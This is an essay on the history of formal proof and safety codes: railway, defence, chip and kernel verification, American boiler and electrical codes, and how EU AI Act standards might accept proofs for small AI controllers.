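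The best-known railway system with proved software, Line 14 of the Paris Metro, opened with driverless trains in October 1998, before the first edition of EN 50128 appeared in 2001. *Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999) describes how the supplier developed the line's safety software using the B method, which the Paris transport authority RATP had promoted and supported. Developers using B first write an abstract description of the system with properties that must always hold, for example that two trains never occupy the same section of track. They then add detail step by step until a tool can translate the description into a program. At each step, a tool lists the statements someone must prove to show that the new version still respects the old one. One such statement might be that if no two trains share a section before the program lets a train move, none do afterwards.

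The program had 86,000 lines of Ada and required 27,800 proofs, according to *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post to a mailing list on system safety. The tool found all but 8.1 per cent of the proofs automatically. People spent 7.1 person-months on the remaining 2,250 or so, less than half an hour per proof. That doesn't include the time they spent writing the descriptions. The developers proved only the properties that mattered for safety.

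In 1998, Claude Hennebert of RATP said that "the software was almost perfect the first time". CLEARSY, which makes the B tool, reprints the remark in *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) to promote the tool. Still, Line 14 has run for more than 25 years, and other customers bought similar systems. Engineers who used B for the Canarsie subway line in New York later wrote that it cost no more than conventional methods. Siemens and Alstom, which dominated the metro market in the 2000s, both reused proved descriptions from one line to the next.

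RATP's support for the B method mattered more than the standard did. RATP was a customer with its own experts, was buying a system with no drivers to correct mistakes, and could refuse software that didn't satisfy it.

### Britain's Defence Standard 00-55

Britain's Ministry of Defence began work in the early 1980s on a standard for safety-critical software in weapons, aircraft and other equipment. Its 1989 draft gave formal methods a central role and set off a dispute among British engineers. *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* (Tierney, 1991) traces that dispute in detail. About a month before the draft came out, an MP asked in Parliament whether formal methods would be compulsory, and the minister replied that consultation would settle how far they would be (Hansard, 1989).

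The ministry issued Interim Defence Standard 00-55 on 5 April 1991. It required developers to specify a system's behaviour formally and to support the design and code with formal arguments. Bradley (1993), in *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55*, stressed that the mandate covered a large and influential part of British industry. The standard was probably the most ambitious attempt anywhere at the time to make formal methods compulsory.

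Engineers disagreed about whether they could comply. Barroca and McDermid, in *Formal Methods*, report that some people thought formal methods would solve the whole problem of safety-critical software, while others thought them nearly useless. Barroca and McDermid saw no standard approach that covered the formal development of such systems from start to finish. Even the standard's testing requirements were difficult to meet. Ould (1991), in *Testing*, compared them with what was then possible and challenged toolmakers to close the gap.

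At least one project, SHOLIS, met the challenge. This computer system, which advises a ship's crew whether a helicopter can operate safely, was the first that engineers built with the aim of meeting all the interim requirements. They wrote about 150 proofs about the specification and checked about 9,000 conditions on the code. In 2000 they reported that the specification proofs had found about 16 per cent of all the faults for 2.5 per cent of the project's effort. Unit testing found almost the same share but took about 25 per cent of the effort. The comparison somewhat overstates proof's advantage, because the first check on any project has the most faults left to find. But the results are hard to reconcile with the view that proof was prohibitively expensive.

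The Ministry of Defence relaxed its demands in the final version of *Def Stan 00-55*, which replaced the interim version on 1 August 1997. Developers could now leave out some techniques at the lower integrity levels if they gave a good reason, according to Escher Technologies, which sells formal methods tools. They still had to write a formal specification at levels 3 and 4. At level 4 they also had to carry out semantic analysis, which means working out mathematically what the code computes.

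On 29 April 2005 the ministry declared 00-55 obsolete. It expected a companion standard, 00-56, to provide guidance on software instead, but *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (Jolliffe, 2014) says this guidance "has proved elusive". Engineers kept downloading the obsolete standard, and the ministry decided to bring it back. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, lists a new edition with a broader scope, dated December 2014.

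The retreat had several causes. In 1991 the tools were immature and few engineers knew how to use them. The ministry also bought much of its equipment from companies that worked to civil or American standards, so insisting on 00-55 would have meant paying for extra work or losing suppliers. Because the ministry had written the rule for its own purchases, it could soften the rule whenever a purchase became awkward, which an airline can't do with an aviation authority's rules.

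### The Orange Book

The US Department of Defense required proof for the highest security rating in its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, which it published in 1983 and revised in 1985. People called the document the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. Government evaluators placed each computer system in one of seven classes, from D at the bottom to A1 at the top.

To reach A1, a developer had to state the system's security policy as a mathematical model. The policy might forbid anyone without clearance from reading a secret file. The developer also had to prove the model consistent, write a formal specification of the system's top-level design, and show that the design obeyed the model, using proof wherever suitable tools existed. An informal argument was enough to connect the design to the code. The department thought anything beyond A1, including proof of the code itself,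 was largely out of reach of the technology of the time.

Only a handful of products ever received an A1 rating. The first was Honeywell's SCOMP, in the mid-1980s. An A1 system had the same security functions as one in B3, the class below, so customers paid more only for stronger evidence of security. Evaluation could take years, and ordinary computers became much faster in the meantime. DEC spent most of the 1980s developing a secure operating system intended for A1, but cancelled it in 1990, during customer trials, because it expected too few sales.

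The government's buying policy helped keep the market for proven systems small. In 1987 it told its agencies to bring multi-user systems up to class C2 by 1992, and C2 required no proof. A company that met C2 could sell to most of the government. The Department of Defense had defined an excellent product but had not committed to buying many. The international Common Criteria later replaced the Orange Book. Their top level also called for formal methods, and few products reached it.

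### Chips after the Pentium error

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. For example, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 is about 1.33382, but the Pentium gave 1.33374. The chip used a table of stored values to divide, and five entries were missing.

Intel estimated that the error affected about one in nine billion random divisions, so a million random tests would have had only about a one in 9,000 chance of revealing it. Intel first offered replacements only to customers who could show that they needed accurate division, then offered them to everyone after a public outcry. The error cost Intel $475 million.

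Chip makers changed their practices even though no regulator required it. Intel's competitor AMD had outside researchers prove the division method of its next processor correct before production. Intel built up its own formal verification group. On the Pentium 4, released in 2000, that group found more than 100 errors before production, including about 20 that the company thought no other check would have caught. Intel's engineers found 7,855 errors in the design in all, so proof accounted for little more than 1 per cent of them. The 20 extra catches were still worthwhile for Intel, which had recently lost $475 million because of a single error.

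Intel used proof as the main check on the part of its Core i7 processor, released in 2008, that carries out calculations, and stopped running the usual tests designed to cover as much of that part as possible. The work took about 20 person-years, and the team judged it competitive with testing.

Proof suits chips better than most software. A circuit has a fixed number of components and so a limited number of states, which lets tools automate much of the proof. Chip operations such as division also have an undisputed definition of correctness. And a manufacturer can't easily repair a chip after selling it, whereas a software company can send out a correction overnight.

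Standard languages for stating chip properties appeared about a decade after the Pentium error. Several companies had developed their own, and in 2002 the industry group Accellera chose IBM's as the basis for a shared language, the Property Specification Language. It became an IEEE standard in 2005, as did SystemVerilog, a design language with its own notation for properties. An engineer can state in one line that a grant must follow every request within one to three ticks of the chip's clock. A simulator can detect violations of that property during tests, and a prover can check whether it holds for every possible sequence of requests.

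So an engineer who only wanted better tests had a reason to write formal properties, which a specialist could prove later. VNN-LIB, the language for neural network properties, has so far been used mainly by people who already want a proof. If test tools could also read VNN-LIB, other developers would have a reason to learn it.

Proof has also improved some internet standards, though no rule required it. Basin and colleagues note that the bodies that write these standards don't routinely use formal methods. TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that protects most web traffic, is an exception. Researchers modelled it while the committee was working through its 28 drafts, and one analysis found a weakness in how the two sides confirm each other's identity. The results strongly influenced the final text. When researchers analysed the 5G protocol after publication, the standards body fixed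 most of the flaws but left a threat to users' privacy, because the existing design made it hard to remove. Proving properties of a standard in draft also saves every company that later implements it from having to discover the same flaw.

### The cost of seL4

The verified kernel seL4 is the usual example of how much work a full proof can take. Counts of that work differ depending on what they include. In 2009 the team reported that the proof took about 20 person-years, less than the 27 given earlier for the project. About nine of the 20 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. That leaves 11 for the proof specific to seL4, or roughly 800 lines of code verified per person-year.

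The team estimated that a second kernel of the same kind would take about eight person-years, including design, code and proof, or about twice the effort of writing a similar kernel conventionally with no special assurance. They also expected it to cost less per line than a conventional high-level security evaluation, which gives weaker evidence. The team had an interest in showing that the method was affordable, and their forecasts were for experienced developers.

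Early tests and ordinary use had revealed 16 defects in the code, and the proof revealed another 144. However, changes to the code took a lot of work. One new feature affected less than 5 per cent of the code, but the team needed about a person-year to repair the proof because the feature broke assumptions that much of the rest depended on.

Line 14 needed far less manual proof than seL4, although its program was nearly ten times as long. Its developers designed the software from the start so that the B tool could handle it, and they proved only safety properties. The seL4 team proved that a fast, intricate program does exactly what its specification says. A product standard that required proof of a few stated properties would therefore cost companies much less than one that required full correctness.

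### VIPER and the word "proved"

Buyers can misunderstand what a proof covers, even when it is presented honestly. In the mid-1980s, researchers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British defence laboratory, designed a small microprocessor called VIPER for safety-critical uses. They described it at several levels, from a short specification of what each instruction does down to the logic gates, and meant to show that each level agreed with the one above.

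Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, used a proof assistant to prove the first step of this chain, from the specification to a more detailed description of how the chip executes instructions. She proved only part of the next step, from that description to the blocks of circuitry. The designers checked the last step, from blocks to gates, by a systematic form of simulation. Cohn warned in print that one can prove things about a mathematical description of a chip but never about the physical chip.

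Promoters of the VIPER microprocessor advertised its design as proved correct. Reviewers working for NASA examined the evidence and concluded that nobody had formally verified the chip, as they understood the term. Charter Technologies, a small company with rights to sell the chip, sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991 for allegedly misrepresenting the proof. The ministry contested the claim. Charter went out of business before the case could be heard, so no court ruled on what "proved" meant.

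Defenders of VIPER reasonably argued that engineers and mathematicians often use "proof" for an argument that convinces competent colleagues, and that by this standard the chip had received unusually thorough scrutiny. Nobody reported a serious fault in the manufactured chips. But a buyer who reads "proved correct" will assume that the chain of proof has no gaps. If a standard lets companies advertise proofs, it should require them to list which descriptions the proof connects and how they checked the remaining steps. For an AI controller, that list would include the steps from the trained network to the software that runs it, and from that software to the hardware.

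### What the successful cases have in common

Four conditions could explain why proof lasted in some fields and faded in others:

| Case | Tools at the time | Cost against testing | Authority able to refuse approval | Trained staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft software | Largely automatic for suitable code | Lower for some stages | Aviation authorities | A few experts supporting ordinary engineers |
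| Paris line 14 | Automatic for 92 per cent of proofs | About equal on a later line | RATP as customer | A specialist team at the supplier |
| Defence Standard 00-55 | Immature in 1991 | Widely feared to be higher, but low on SHOLIS | The ministry, which could relax its own rule | Scarce |
| Orange Book class A1 | Usable for designs, not code | An extra cost | Evaluators, but few buyers required A1 | Scarce |
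| Intel's processors | Largely automatic for many circuits | Competitive for some parts of a chip | None | Specialists the company employed |
| seL4 | Partly built by the team itself | About double an unassured kernel, by the team's forecast | None | Researchers |

Proof spread least in the two cases where a government demanded it, and Intel adopted it without a mandate, so mandates don't explain the pattern. An authority that could refuse approval helped with aircraft and in Paris, but Intel faced no such authority, and Britain's ministry had that power and still backed down.

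Widespread training wasn't necessary either. At Dassault, one expert set up the analysis, and non-specialist engineers could then rerun and update it. Airbus built proof into its existing process and changed little besides the design stage and the unit checks. Companies needed a few people with deep knowledge and many who could write a precise requirement, similar to the division of university teaching suggested earlier.

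Good tools come closer to explaining the pattern. In all three commercial successes, software did most of the proving, and engineers had chosen or designed a part of the product that the software could handle. But tools alone weren't enough, since most companies copied neither SHOLIS, which showed in the 1990s that a capable team could meet the British requirements, nor seL4, which showed in 2009 that a full proof of a kernel was possible.

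Tools and money together best explain where proof lasted. It lasted where it replaced an expense the company already had and where the company could reuse the work. Airbus had to verify every function anyway, so a cheaper method saved it money with each new version. Siemens could sell a proved design to another city. Intel had learned how much an undetected error costs, and it checks similar circuits in every generation of chips. For A1, by contrast, developers did the proofs on top of everything required for B3, and few customers paid them for it. Interviews with current users of verification are consistent with this explanation. Brugger and colleagues found that 22 of 29 decide whether proof is worthwhile mainly by how critical the software is.

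This explanation fits 00-55 least well, since proof seems to have saved effort on SHOLIS, the one project with good figures. Before SHOLIS, contractors may not have believed that proof would save effort, and the ministry had already softened the rule by the time the project's results appeared. Six famous cases also can't settle the question, because companies that tried proof and gave up rarely publish an account of it.

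If the explanation is right, an authority can encourage proof most effectively by requiring thorough evidence of safety and then accepting proof in place of some of the tests. Aviation worked this way. ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to state a proof about a neural network, but it doesn't require any tests that the proof could replace, so a company that produces one gets nothing in return. The committee working on TS 22440, the coming specification for AI in functional safety, could let proof replace some tests for small controllers. A manufacturer that proved its pump controller never orders a dose above 1.4 could then skip the tests of that limit, though it would still have to test the sensor and the pump.

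## How boiler and electrical codes became binding

An engineering society can write a safety code, but only a government can require everyone to follow it. After a century of frequent boiler explosions, the American boiler code began as advice from a private society and became law in nearly every state.

### Steamboats and the first federal laws

James Watt refused to build high-pressure steam engines because he thought they would explode. Other engineers built them after his patent expired in 1800, and steamboat owners were among the first to use them widely. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. Nancy Leveson, one of the leaders of the ACM's licensing inquiry, cites these figures in an essay reprinted in the IEEE Product Safety Engineering Society's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021).

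At first nobody understood why boilers exploded. One popular theory was that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen blew up. After a boiler explosion killed about 60 people on one boat in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. Its researchers burst test boilers, disproved the hydrogen theory and published guidelines for safer construction.

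Congress passed a weak law in 1838. It required inspectors to examine boilers twice a year but didn't say what to look for, and the inspectors' only income was the $5 that the boat's owner paid for each inspection. A second law, in 1852, gave inspectors government pay and required them to test each boiler once a year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. It also required a safety valve in a locked case, so that the crew couldn't tamper with it.

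Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, tested whether these laws worked on the western rivers. Their figures imply 16 explosions in 1852 and five in 1853, even though traffic grew. But the number of explosions per mile travelled had already fallen by about 90 per cent since 1825, as builders improved their boilers and crews gained experience. The economists therefore projected the earlier trend forward and found that the actual rate from 1853 to 1860 was on average about 63 per cent below the projection. They found no measurable effect from the 1838 law.

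The size of the second law's effect is somewhat uncertain because, shortly before 1852, owners had begun to install a pump that kept boilers supplied with water while a boat was docked, when most explosions happened. Langlois and colleagues also found a drop, though a less clear one, when they tested 1854 or 1856 as the law's date instead. Still, the contrast between the two laws suggests that inspection helps when inspectors have a real test to apply and don't depend on the owner for their pay.

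### Insurers as inspectors

Insurers did much of the inspection of factory boilers, which the 1852 law did not cover. In 1855 steam users in Manchester, England, formed an association to inspect one another's boilers. A company that combined inspection with insurance followed in 1859. The first such company in America, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, opened in 1866, a year after boilers on the steamship Sultana exploded and more than 1,500 people died.

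*Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper by Fitch from about 1916, describes the business from the inside. In Hartford's early days, a factory with two boilers might pay $40 a year for $4,000 of cover. By Fitch's time, about half of all premiums went on inspection, because finding a defect cost less than paying for an explosion. Between 1906 and 1915, inspectors found nearly 1.7 million defects, more than a tenth of them dangerous. Insurers also learned which customers were risky. Sawmills, for example, had more explosions than power companies, partly because they maintained their boilers poorly.

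Hartford's records also supplied national statistics. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, first published in March 1881, used them to report that 170 boilers exploded in 1880, killing 259 people. The engineering manual *Steam* gives 198 explosions for 1887 and about the same yearly average over a decade. About 100,000 boilers were in service by 1890, so roughly one in 500 exploded each year.

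Insurance reduced the danger but did not end it. Owners could choose not to insure, and they were running their boilers at higher pressures. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) recounts in *The True Harnessing of Steam* that typical working pressure rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890.

### The Brockton explosion

On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. Part of the building collapsed and caught fire, killing 58 people and injuring 117. Hartford had insured and inspected the boiler since it was made in 1891, and its inspector had checked it less than three months before the explosion and found no defects.

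*The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), an article in Hartford's magazine *The Locomotive*, attributed the explosion to a hidden crack. The boiler had lap seams, in which the edges of a curved plate overlap and rivets hold them together. Because the shell is not quite round at the overlap, it bends slightly whenever the pressure changes. A crack can start on the surface where the overlapping edges touch, and nobody can see it until it has gone all the way through the plate.

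Hartford had an obvious interest in calling the crack undetectable, but two state inspectors also told the inquest that it was. The district attorney found nobody criminally responsible and said the moral blame lay with whoever had devised this type of boiler. Some steam enthusiasts on the railway preservation forum that reprints The Locomotive's report instead blame the punching of rivet holes, which hardened the surrounding metal. In both explanations, the fault lay in how the boiler was designed and built, which an inspector could do little about once it was finished.

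### From Massachusetts to a national code

Massachusetts acted after another fatal explosion, at a shoe factory in Lynn in December 1906. Its legislature passed a boiler law in 1907, and a five-member Board of Boiler Rules published detailed rules in 1908, according to ASME's *Engineering History*.

Some manufacturers had wanted common rules before Brockton. Meier's *Revision of Boiler Laws of United States Steamboat Inspection Service* (1903) describes how a committee of the boiler makers' association pressed federal inspectors to revise their rules as part of its campaign for a uniform specification. Without one, a company that sold boilers in several states would have had to build to different rules in each. Meier, who ran a boiler company, later became president of ASME and proposed a national code in 1911. A former member of the Massachusetts board chaired the committee that wrote it.

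The first edition, dated 1914 and published in 1915, had 114 small pages. Its basic rule for a cylindrical boiler is a short calculation. Steam at pressure P, in a cylinder of radius R with walls of thickness t, stretches the metal around the cylinder with a stress of PR/t. The code allowed one-fifth of the stress that would break the plate, reduced further because a riveted seam is weaker than solid metal. If S is the plate's breaking strength and E is the strength of the seam as a fraction of the plate's, then:

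highest permitted pressure = S × t × E ÷ (5 × R)

The Brockton boiler had a radius of 36 inches and plates three-eighths of an inch thick. If its steel broke at 55,000 pounds per square inch and its seams were 70 per cent as strong as the plate, the limit would be 55,000 × 0.375 × 0.7 ÷ 180, or about 80 pounds per square inch.

This formula cannot reveal a hidden crack, because it assumes that the seam is sound. The committee prohibited lap seams along the length of large boilers. According to the hobby magazine Farm Collector, it did so because cracks in these seams develop slowly and out of sight. Manufacturers had to use butt joints, in which the edges of the plate meet and metal strips cover the join, so the shell stays round.

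Some manufacturers opposed the code's limits on pressure, and railway managers wanted separate inspection rules. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer who made boilers, accused ASME of underhand dealings and of trying to sabotage his company.

ASME could not compel anyone to follow its code, so states adopted it one at a time. A state can do this with a sentence in its regulations, so legislators don't have to work out technical details such as rivet spacing. The Code of Massachusetts Regulations' *Standards Adopted*, for example, requires boiler makers to follow ASME's standards or other recognised ones. Justice Blackmun noted in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) that 46 states and all but one of Canada's provinces had adopted the boiler code. South Carolina did not pass a boiler law until 2005, a hundred years after Brockton, and the bulletin of the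 National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors ran an article on why it had taken so long.

### Whether the code made boilers safer

Boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States in 1905, according to Leveson. In 2000, accidents with boilers and other pressure vessels killed 14, according to Plumbing & Mechanical's *Boiler, Pressure Vessel Accidents Up 24 Percent in 2000*. ASME's code may be one reason for the fall, but steel, training and sources of power also changed over that period.

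Britain made its boilers much safer without ASME's code. Only 14 people died in boiler explosions there in 1905. British boilers had to meet high standards by then, and insurers and users' associations had been inspecting them for half a century. Fitch also thought that American industry was growing too hastily.

Better materials and workmanship had begun to make boilers safer before the code existed. One cause of weak seams was "drifting", in which workers forced misaligned rivet holes into line with a steel pin. The engineer Jeter told boiler manufacturers that reputable companies no longer knowingly allowed it. The code mostly matched what those companies already did. It would have made more difference to their less careful competitors, who could no longer sell cheaper, more dangerous boilers in states that enforced the code.

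Training probably did little to prevent explosions like Brockton's. The factory's chief engineer, who died in the explosion, had a first-class licence and twelve years' experience. Training matters more for the accidents that still happen. Almost 90 per cent of the accidents reported in 2000 were due to human error, according to Plumbing & Mechanical. Only one death that year was due to faulty design or manufacture, according to Bulk Transporter's *Boiler, Pressure Vessel Accidents Post Increase*. An effective design code would be expected to produce this pattern, but so would better steel and welding.

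Electric motors can't explain any improvement before about 1916, when Fitch wrote that electricity had not yet seriously affected boiler insurance. They must have saved many lives later, because a factory that bought electricity no longer needed a boiler next to its workers, although the power station usually had one.

Locomotives help to separate these explanations. They still ran on steam in the 1910s, most had no boiler insurance, and ASME's first code was for stationary boilers. Fitch reports that explosions became noticeably rarer within a few years of federal regulators taking control of locomotive design and inspection. That was only a year or two of data, but it agrees with the steamboat study. Compulsory rules probably saved lives, on top of an improvement that was already under way. It is unclear how much of the fall since 1905 is due to ASME's code.

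### Underwriters Laboratories

Fire insurers went further than boiler insurers and created a separate testing body. Electric light was new and faulty installations were starting fires, so in 1893 insurers sent William Merrill, an electrical engineer, to examine the wiring at the world's fair in Chicago. The next year, insurers' associations paid for him to open a small laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1901. It published its first standard, for fire doors, in 1903.

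Manufacturers submitted products to UL before any law required it. An insurer could charge more for a building with untested equipment, or refuse to cover it, so builders and shops preferred products that UL had listed. Insurers had a strong reason to want honest tests because they paid for fire damage.

Insurers also helped write the first National Electrical Code, a set of rules for wiring buildings, in 1897. Cities and states then made it law, much as they did with the boiler code. Since the 1970s, federal rules have generally required employers to use electrical equipment that a recognised laboratory has approved. By then UL had decades of experience and a long list of standards, so regulators could require testing without first inventing the tests.

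A laboratory like UL for small AI controllers could check a manufacturer's proof with an independent program, then test whether the stated range of inputs matches the inputs the device receives in use. It would need funding. Fire insurers paid for UL because they were already losing money on electrical fires. Whether AI insurers will face similar losses depends on who is liable for harm caused by AI.

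### The Hydrolevel case

Once a code has legal force, a company can profit from controlling how people interpret it. ASME's code required heating boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets too low. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had more than 70 per cent of the market for these devices. A smaller company, Hydrolevel, sold one with a short time delay, so that surges in the boiler's water wouldn't keep triggering the cutoff needlessly. In early 1971 an important customer of M&M switched to Hydrolevel.

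John James, a vice president of M&M, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. The subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, was an executive at Hartford, which insured the Brockton boiler. They drafted a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a delay met the code, and another M&M executive signed it. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply. It went out on ASME's stationery and said that with a delay there was "no positive assurance" that the water would stay at a safe level.

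That reasoning was wrong. Suppose the water falls by one inch a minute and the delay lasts 30 seconds. A sensor placed an inch above the danger line would cut off the fuel with half an inch to spare. But M&M's sales staff could now tell customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code. ASME wrote to Hydrolevel in 1972 that the code did not prohibit delays, but customers remained wary. ASME's investigation cleared its officials, and James's part became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel eventually sold everything for salvage value except its lawsuit.

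The Supreme Court ruled six to three that ASME was liable under competition law, although its volunteers had acted for their employers' benefit. Justice Blackmun called the society in effect "an extra-governmental agency" and reasoned that it was best placed to prevent such abuse. Justice Powell, dissenting, noted that ASME answered 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and thought it unjust that one dishonest answer could ruin a non-profit society. A jury trial had led to a $7.5 million judgment against ASME, which an appeals court sent back for recalculation. M&M and Hartford had settled for a total of $800,000.

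Powell's argument about the money had some merit, but the ruling's supporters could show that ASME was able to prevent a repetition. After the affair, ASME began publishing its written answers so that competitors and independent engineers could spot a bad one. In *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011), the American Society of Civil Engineers defends industry's place on committees, provided that the different interests are balanced and members disclose their own.

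A committee on AI proofs would face the same temptation. It would have to decide, for example, whether a proof still counts if the verifier ignores rounding errors. An employee of a verifier company could answer in a way that excluded a rival's tool, and few outsiders would know enough to object. Two simple precautions would be to publish each question and answer and to bar anyone with a stake in the answer from drafting it.

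### How AI differs from boilers

Boiler explosions were frequent and obvious, so Hartford could count them and work out which kinds of boiler failed at the highest rate. Harm from AI is often harder to recognise. If a chatbot gives someone bad medical advice, the person may never learn that it was bad, and a doctor who treats the resulting harm may never hear about the chatbot.

Engineers could also measure the pressure in a boiler with a gauge and relieve it with a valve. Similarly, the maker of the infusion pump's controller can state a range of readings, and a sensor can detect when one falls outside it. A language model has no single quantity that shows how close it is to failing.

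Congress regulated steamboats in 1838, when many engineers still misunderstood why boilers exploded. By 1915, though, the committee could write a formula that held for any sound cylinder of known metal. No comparable formula relates a language model's size or training to the chance that it will do harm.

Boilers changed slowly, so insurers' data on past losses were a fair guide to future ones. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a new model may fail in ways the old one did not. Even boiler insurers could not predict the worst accidents. Fitch compared such predictions to forecasting an earthquake from earlier ones, and recommended the best possible inspection instead. If an AI system could cause a much larger disaster than Brockton, society would have less opportunity to learn from accidents.

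The Brockton boiler is closer to a modern AI model in that it passed every inspection with a fault that no inspector could find. ASME's committee was able to prohibit the design because manufacturers already knew how to make a safer one, the butt joint. Regulators could likewise prohibit untested or unproved controllers for infusion pumps, where a provable design is within reach, but nobody has yet invented such a design for large language models.

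## How AI standards gain legal force

American states gave ASME's boiler code legal force by referring to it in their regulations. Legislators can do the same with an AI standard. A standard also becomes hard to ignore if courts use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care, insurers refuse to cover companies that ignore it, or governments buy only from suppliers that follow it.

### Presumption of conformity

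The European Union has gone furthest in tying AI law to standards. Its AI Act sets duties for the makers of "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, includes among its examples software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI safety components in transport or robot-assisted surgery.

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally stated only essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. The AI Act, for example, requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate and robust, but doesn't say how robust an infusion pump's controller has to be. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission explains how a standard fills that gap:

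1. The Commission asks a recognised standards organisation to write the standard. A European standard that results from such a request is a harmonised standard. For AI, the Commission made its request in 2023 and revised it in 2025.
2. A committee writes a draft and opens it to public comment, in a stage called the enquiry.
3. The national standards bodies normally hold a formal vote on the final text.
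4. The Commission checks that the text covers the legal requirements it is meant to cover.
5. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which gives the standard its legal effect.
6. A product that meets the standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

The European Parliament or a member state can still object after step 5, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

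Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a pump manufacturer that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A manufacturer that doesn't must find its own way to show that its controller is robust enough. Under some product laws, following harmonised standards also spares a company an outside assessment. A standards committee could use these strong incentives to promote proof. A harmonised standard that accepted a proved dose limit in place of some tests would give the manufacturer legal certainty as well as a saving, much as DO-333 did for aircraft makers.

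Such a clause would do well under the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and objectively verifiable. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. A proof that an independent program can recheck fits these criteria better than most other evidence of safety.

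### The state of the European drafts

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations for general and electrical subjects, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The committee took five years to produce its first standard for the AI Act, EN 18286. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standard sets requirements for quality management systems at companies in any industry. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 12 July 2026 as the date of its adoption and 14 October as the date of its legal effect, after citation in the Official Journal.

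EN 18286 is a process standard. The AI Act requires a quality management system, so JTC 21 had to write one regardless of the checklist's criteria for product properties. The committee couldn't adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the international process standard for AI, because the Commission had ruled it unsuitable, partly because it and the Act treat "risk" differently. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which might include its profits. The AI Act is about harm to people's health, safety and rights. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the draft, adamleonsmith explains that "quality" in the standard means compliance with the whole Act. A company can therefore fail an audit under EN 18286 for neglecting the public even if it manages its own business risks well.

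The other standards are still drafts. JTC 21 sent CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) to the enquiry stage in May 2026. The same month it sent out drafts on cybersecurity and on logging, which means recording what a system does. An online catalogue has entries for both, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, with the dates by which they should have reached that stage:

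| Standard | Subject | Enquiry due | Enquiry began | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | – | October 2025 | July 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | – | May 2026 | – |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | August 2025 | May 2026 | Listed for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | February 2025 | May 2026 | Listed for May 2027 |

Outsiders can't easily tell whether any draft requires mathematical proof, because CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with the bodies that take part. A general requirement for proof would be very surprising, since the AI Act doesn't mention one and the same standards have to serve companies that sort job applications, where nobody can write a complete specification of a fair decision. JTC 21 could more realistically accept proof as one way to show that a small controller is robust, perhaps by referring to ISO/IEC 24029-2,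 the international standard on formal methods for neural networks.

Such a clause would have to pass the Commission's review. In February 2025, about a dozen officials read all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements and with how the standards fitted together. A clause stating only that companies "may use formal methods where appropriate" would probably raise the same concern about detail. To be useful, it would have to specify which properties a company can prove, for which inputs, and which tests the proof replaces.

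JTC 21 also has less time to consider new ideas than it once did. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets the organisations publish an AI standard without the formal vote if the enquiry goes well. The committee then saves comments from the enquiry for the next edition, so it could postpone a clause on proof that someone proposes at that stage.

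### The postponed duties

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed them. By the original date, the Commission had not yet cited any standard for these duties. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, sixteen months later than first planned. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned.

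Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, gave the delay in standards as a main reason for delaying the law. They argued that companies would have had to spend much more to comply without standards. They also cited missing guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities, so JTC 21 was not solely responsible. But its lateness helped to delay the law, which is a risk of leaving legal details to standards written by a private committee.

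The Commission could have written its own technical rules, which the AI Act calls common specifications. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to, though it might reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the Act too demanding, thinks the EU wasted the delay. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU only gained time. The extra time could help provable safety if JTC 21 used it to write a clause on small controllers, but the new dates don't require that.

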